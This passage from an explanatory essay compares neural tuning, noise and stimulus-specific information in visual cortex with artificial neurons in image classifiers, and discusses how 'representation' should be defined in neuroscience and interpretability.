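| 20° (steepest point) | 30.3 | 1.52 | 0.076 | 3.6° |
| 28.3° (most informative) | 18.4 | 1.30 | 0.092 | 3.3° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.013 | 8.9° |

The most informative angle is farther from the peak than the steepest point because Poisson noise shrinks as the firing rate falls. Real neurons usually fire a little at every angle, which adds noise on the flanks and moves the most informative angle towards the peak. Butts and Goldman used a constant background of 16 percent of the maximum for neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. With that background, the most informative angle is about 1.24 widths from the peak, where the neuron fires at about 55 percent of its maximum.

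### How noise moves the best-encoded stimulus

Fisher information only covers telling a stimulus from its close neighbours. Butts and Goldman wanted a measure of how well a response identifies a stimulus among all the possibilities. They took the uncertainty about the angle before the response, $H[\Theta]$, subtracted the uncertainty that remains after a response $r$, and averaged the result over the responses that an angle $\theta$ produces:

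$$\mathrm{SSI}(\theta) = \sum_r p(r \mid \theta)\,\big(H[\Theta] - H[\Theta \mid r]\big)$$

By this measure, called "stimulus-specific information", the best-encoded angles for a bell-shaped curve with a width of 30 degrees and little noise were 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest points. When the noise was four times as strong, the best-encoded angle was at the peak.

With little noise, a moderate firing rate can only come from a narrow range of angles on each side of the peak. With more noise, it could also come from an angle nearer the peak that happened to produce few spikes, or from one farther away that happened to produce many. A very high rate remains informative because stimuli far from the peak rarely cause it. Low rates are the least informative at either noise level, since every angle far from the peak produces them. La Rosa and colleagues similarly found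 that weak activations in image classifiers rarely matched a specific concept.

Measurements show that V1 neurons can best encode either the angle at the peak of their tuning curve or angles on its flanks. A neuron with the average firing rate best encoded the angle at its peak. One that fired three times as much, and so had less noise relative to its signal, encoded angles on the flanks slightly better. Counting spikes for longer has the same effect as firing faster. According to *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, the average count grows in proportion to time while its standard deviation grows more slowly, so the angle at the peak is encoded best mainly with short counting times, strong noise and small groups of neurons.

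Butts and Goldman also modelled a wind-sensitive neuron in the cricket. At the measured noise level, the neuron best encoded wind directions 67 degrees from its peak, but when they tripled the noise, it best encoded the direction at its peak. Crickets have four such neurons, however, which together average out some of the noise. When Butts and Goldman calculated what one neuron adds to the other three, its contribution was greatest at the peak only when the noise was five times the measured level.

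Which neurons are most useful can depend more on the task than on the noise. If an animal only has to distinguish two directions six degrees apart, the neurons with a steep slope between them are the most useful at every noise level. If it has to distinguish opposite directions, the most useful neurons have their peak at one of the two. Butts and Goldman use this to reconcile two studies of motion perception in monkeys, one of which supported the slope and the other the peak. Detecting whether a feature is present is usually more like distinguishing opposite directions, which favours looking at strong responses.

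### Neurons with preferred and anti-preferred images

A tuning curve for angle shows which angles leave a neuron quiet, but not whether any image pushes it below its resting rate. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex that responds to shapes, textures and colours. They recorded neurons in macaques looking at natural images and measured the skewness of each neuron's responses. A skewness near 2 means a few images produce very strong responses and most produce almost none, while a value near zero means the responses spread out in both directions.

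| Stage | Neurons in the macaque | Neurons in ResNet50, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.17 (V1) | 0.99 |
| Middle | 0.87 (V4) | 2.06 |
| Late | 0.69 (inferior temporal cortex) | 4.43 |

Median skewness rises steeply through the layers of the image classifier but not through the stages of the visual cortex. This alone doesn't prove that images suppress cortical neurons, because their responses could be spread evenly and still all lie above the resting rate. Gondur and colleagues therefore trained a model of each V4 neuron, ran 500,000 photographs through it, and showed the monkeys the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted responses.

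The typical response to a preferred image was higher than 98.5 percent of a neuron's responses to random images, and the typical response to an "anti-preferred" image was higher than only 5.5 percent. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than the blank grey screen that followed them. This comparison could slightly exaggerate the suppression if neurons rebound when the image disappears, but the anti-preferred images clearly suppressed firing. They also contained visual features, and some were as vivid as the preferred images.

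Suppression is visible in these neurons because they fire at rest. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second when the screen is grey and only 5 when it shows a certain texture. The drop is measurable even if nothing else in the image excites the neuron, because the resting rate acts like a positive bias. A ReLU neuron that is silent at rest would stay at zero under the same suppression.

Noise makes suppression harder to detect than this example suggests. In a 100-millisecond window, like the one Gondur and colleagues used, a neuron with a resting rate of 20 spikes per second fires two spikes on average. With Poisson noise, it fires none in about 14 percent of windows even without suppression. Over 20 presentations, though, we would expect about 40 spikes at rest and only 10 with the texture, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

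In one experiment, participants saw two images and chose the one they thought would make a model of a V4 neuron respond more. They did best after seeing examples of both preferred and anti-preferred images, while either kind alone helped little more than no examples. For neurons in ResNet50, adding anti-preferred images to the preferred ones made no difference to people's predictions. Hamblin and colleagues similarly found that people can't make sense of the inhibiting images in later layers of InceptionV1. Inhibition may be less orderly in image classifiers than in the cortex.

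Anti-preferred images can help describe even an artificial neuron that fires for only one thing. Gondur and colleagues trained a network to imitate ResNet50 neurons from a small set of images. Preferred images worked better than random ones, and a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked best. In their example of a dog detector, a network trained only on images of dogs may learn to respond to differences between breeds and never learn that the detector ignores cats and aeroplanes.

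In V4, a neuron's preferred feature barely predicted its anti-preferred one. The activation definition would therefore assign one feature to a typical neuron of this kind, while the sensitivity definition would assign it two seemingly unrelated features. The second feature helps with recognising objects. When Gondur and colleagues kept only the responses above a threshold, they needed 2.5 times as many model neurons to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet50's pre-activations, the factor was 1.6. Both figures come from noise-free models, so they may overstate how much real neurons gain from suppression.

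### Four dimensions of representation

Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to several features. The concept is close to polysemanticity, but the features don't have to be unrelated. In the parietal cortex, for example, some activity depends on both the number and the size of the items in an image.

Such cases raise the question of what evidence we should require before saying that neural activity represents a feature. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into four kinds. In their example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. The feature $s$ is the apple's ripeness, and $n$ stands for other features, such as colour. The response of some neurons is $r$. $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing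 one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

| Dimension | What it means for ripeness | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The response carries information about ripeness | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ |
| Specificity | Ripeness explains most of the variation in the response | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ |
| Invariance | For a given ripeness, the response doesn't depend on colour | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$ |
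| Functionality | The person uses the response in deciding whether to eat | Experiments that change the response |

If all the ripe apples are red and the unripe ones green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues therefore recommend a variety that can be green when ripe, just as an experimenter would want photographs of snouts without collars.

"Sensitivity" here ignores whether a response rises or falls, and it isn't a slope. A response that falls as apples ripen scores as high as one that rises by the same amount. A U-shaped response can also score high, although its correlation with the feature may be zero. In medical testing, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which is a different measure.

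The score also depends on how often the features occur. In the collection of 100,000 photographs, the snout neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ has a sensitivity, in Pohl and colleagues' sense, of 0.21 for snouts and 0.002 for grass. Among the 2,000 photographs with snouts, however, the neuron fires exactly when there is no grass, so its sensitivity to grass is 1. Under the sensitivity definition, the neuron represents grass in both sets of photographs, because adding grass to a photograph with a snout silences the neuron.

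Pohl and colleagues' "conditional sensitivity", which measures the information with the other features held fixed, is closer to that definition. Holding them fixed matters for a neuron that fires when exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the neuron's firing carries no information about either one alone. Once we know whether the second feature is present, we can tell with certainty from the firing whether the first is.

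Plettscher's sensitivity definition thus concerns sensitivity in this broad sense. The activation definition, read comparatively, covers only the cases in which the feature raises the response. Read absolutely, it can be met even when the feature doesn't raise the response. Neither definition requires specificity, so a neuron can represent five features at once. Neither requires invariance, since an effect in one context is enough. Neither definition addresses functionality.

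Sensitivity alone, without specificity and invariance, can't explain why neuroscientists say that the face area of the brain represents faces and the retina doesn't. Information about a feature can only stay the same or shrink from one processing stage to the next, so the retina carries at least as much information about whether a face is present as the face area does. But specificity for complex features and invariance to simple ones, such as position, tend to increase along the way.

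The strongest evidence for functionality comes from changing neurons' responses directly. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrically stimulating neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion biased monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction. Recordings alone can't rule out that the activity spills over from neighbouring neurons and has no influence on the decision.

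### Should "representation" have a precise definition?

Pohl and colleagues think that neuroscientists already agree implicitly on what counts as evidence of representation, but a survey suggests less agreement. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked researchers to describe hypothetical findings, such as a brain area that responds only to faces or one that also responds to houses. According to the podcast episode *Clarifying the fuzzy concept of representation in neuroscience and beyond*, they concluded that researchers use the term "representation" in a confused and unclear way, though they later argued that differing uses may be acceptable.

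Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, want scientists to make clear what they mean by "representation". Penn Today's *Defining neural representation* illustrates their three aspects with a mouse that sees a predator. Some neural activity correlates with the predator, causes the mouse to flee, and exists because fleeing helps mice survive. Each aspect builds on the one before. An earlier version, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), also required that blocking the activity block the behaviour. Redundant neurons would fail this test, just as they can make ablation look harmless in artificial networks.

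The purpose matters because neural activity correlates with many things, so correlation alone can't determine which one it represents. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows larger. The activity that makes them flee corresponds to a pattern of light, but Baker and colleagues point out that researchers usually take it to represent something dangerous, which the light itself is not. Purpose also makes mistakes possible. Activity that is there to signal danger misrepresents a harmless shadow, whereas nothing would count as a misrepresentation if representation were only correlation.

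Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* that a precise definition of neuronal representation would be premature. The concept is meant to help explain how brains see, remember and decide, and nobody yet knows whether the explanation will involve single neurons, whole networks or something else. They therefore think scientists must tolerate the ambiguity for now, although they don't defend every loose use of the word. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see spots of light, which shows that neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say these neurons represent light, because only their response to light helps explain vision.

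A reader commenting on the article by Pohl and colleagues asks how scientists will recognise success if they can't yet say what they are looking for. The reader considers "representation" a category error that more data won't fix, because correlations can't settle what something means. That goes too far if the word is only shorthand for the four kinds of relation described in the article, since experiments can test each of them. But the objection is fair when researchers use the word without saying which relation they have found.

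Under both the activation and the sensitivity definition, retinal neurons would represent pressure. Plettscher's restriction to task-relevant features partly solves this problem, since pressure on the eye is irrelevant to recognising objects. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) looks to later processing for a solution and argues that what a representation is for also depends on the parts of the system that use it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's tolerance makes sense for a broad research programme, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count the features a neuron represents, because the count depends on the definition.

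### Neurons without noise

Invariance, functionality and suppression below a resting level apply easily to artificial neurons, but the measures of information need more care because an artificial neuron normally produces exactly the same output each time it receives the same input. If the noise in a tuning curve shrinks towards zero, the Fisher information grows without limit wherever the slope isn't zero, so it can't distinguish a steep slope from a slight one.

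Mutual information has the same problem. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 0.001c)$, where $a$ is either 0 or 1 and $c$ can be any value from 0 to 1. The output lies between 0 and 0.001 or between 2 and 2.001, so it determines both features exactly. By Pohl and colleagues' measure, the neuron is perfectly sensitive to $c$, although $c$ changes the output by at most 0.001. Samanta and colleagues' suppressed GELU outputs came close to this. Pohl and colleagues say that their formalism suits artificial networks, but anyone applying it to exact activations has to decide how small a difference a later layer can distinguish.

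The variation that other features cause is a natural substitute for noise. Butts and Goldman count unmeasured aspects of the stimulus as part of a neuron's variability. In the earlier calculation for a network with 512 features in 64 dimensions, the neuron's main feature raised the pre-activation by 1, while the other features together shifted it by about 0.2. If we treat that shift as random noise with a fixed spread, the Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance. For the main feature, this gives $1^2/0.2^2 = 25$ while the neuron is active, so one could estimate the feature's coefficient to within about 0.2. For a feature with a slope of 0.1, the information is at most 0.25 and the typical error is 2, twice the coefficient's whole range.

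This ratio also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron's activations. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by ten multiplies both the squared slope and the variance by a hundred, so the ratio stays the same. For Poisson neurons, by contrast, multiplying the firing rate by ten multiplies the information by ten, because a spike is a natural unit and more spikes average out more noise.

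However, because interference from other features isn't random, the next layer may be able to subtract part of it using the outputs it receives from other neurons. The ratio for a single neuron can therefore underestimate how much information the whole layer gives the network about a weak feature.
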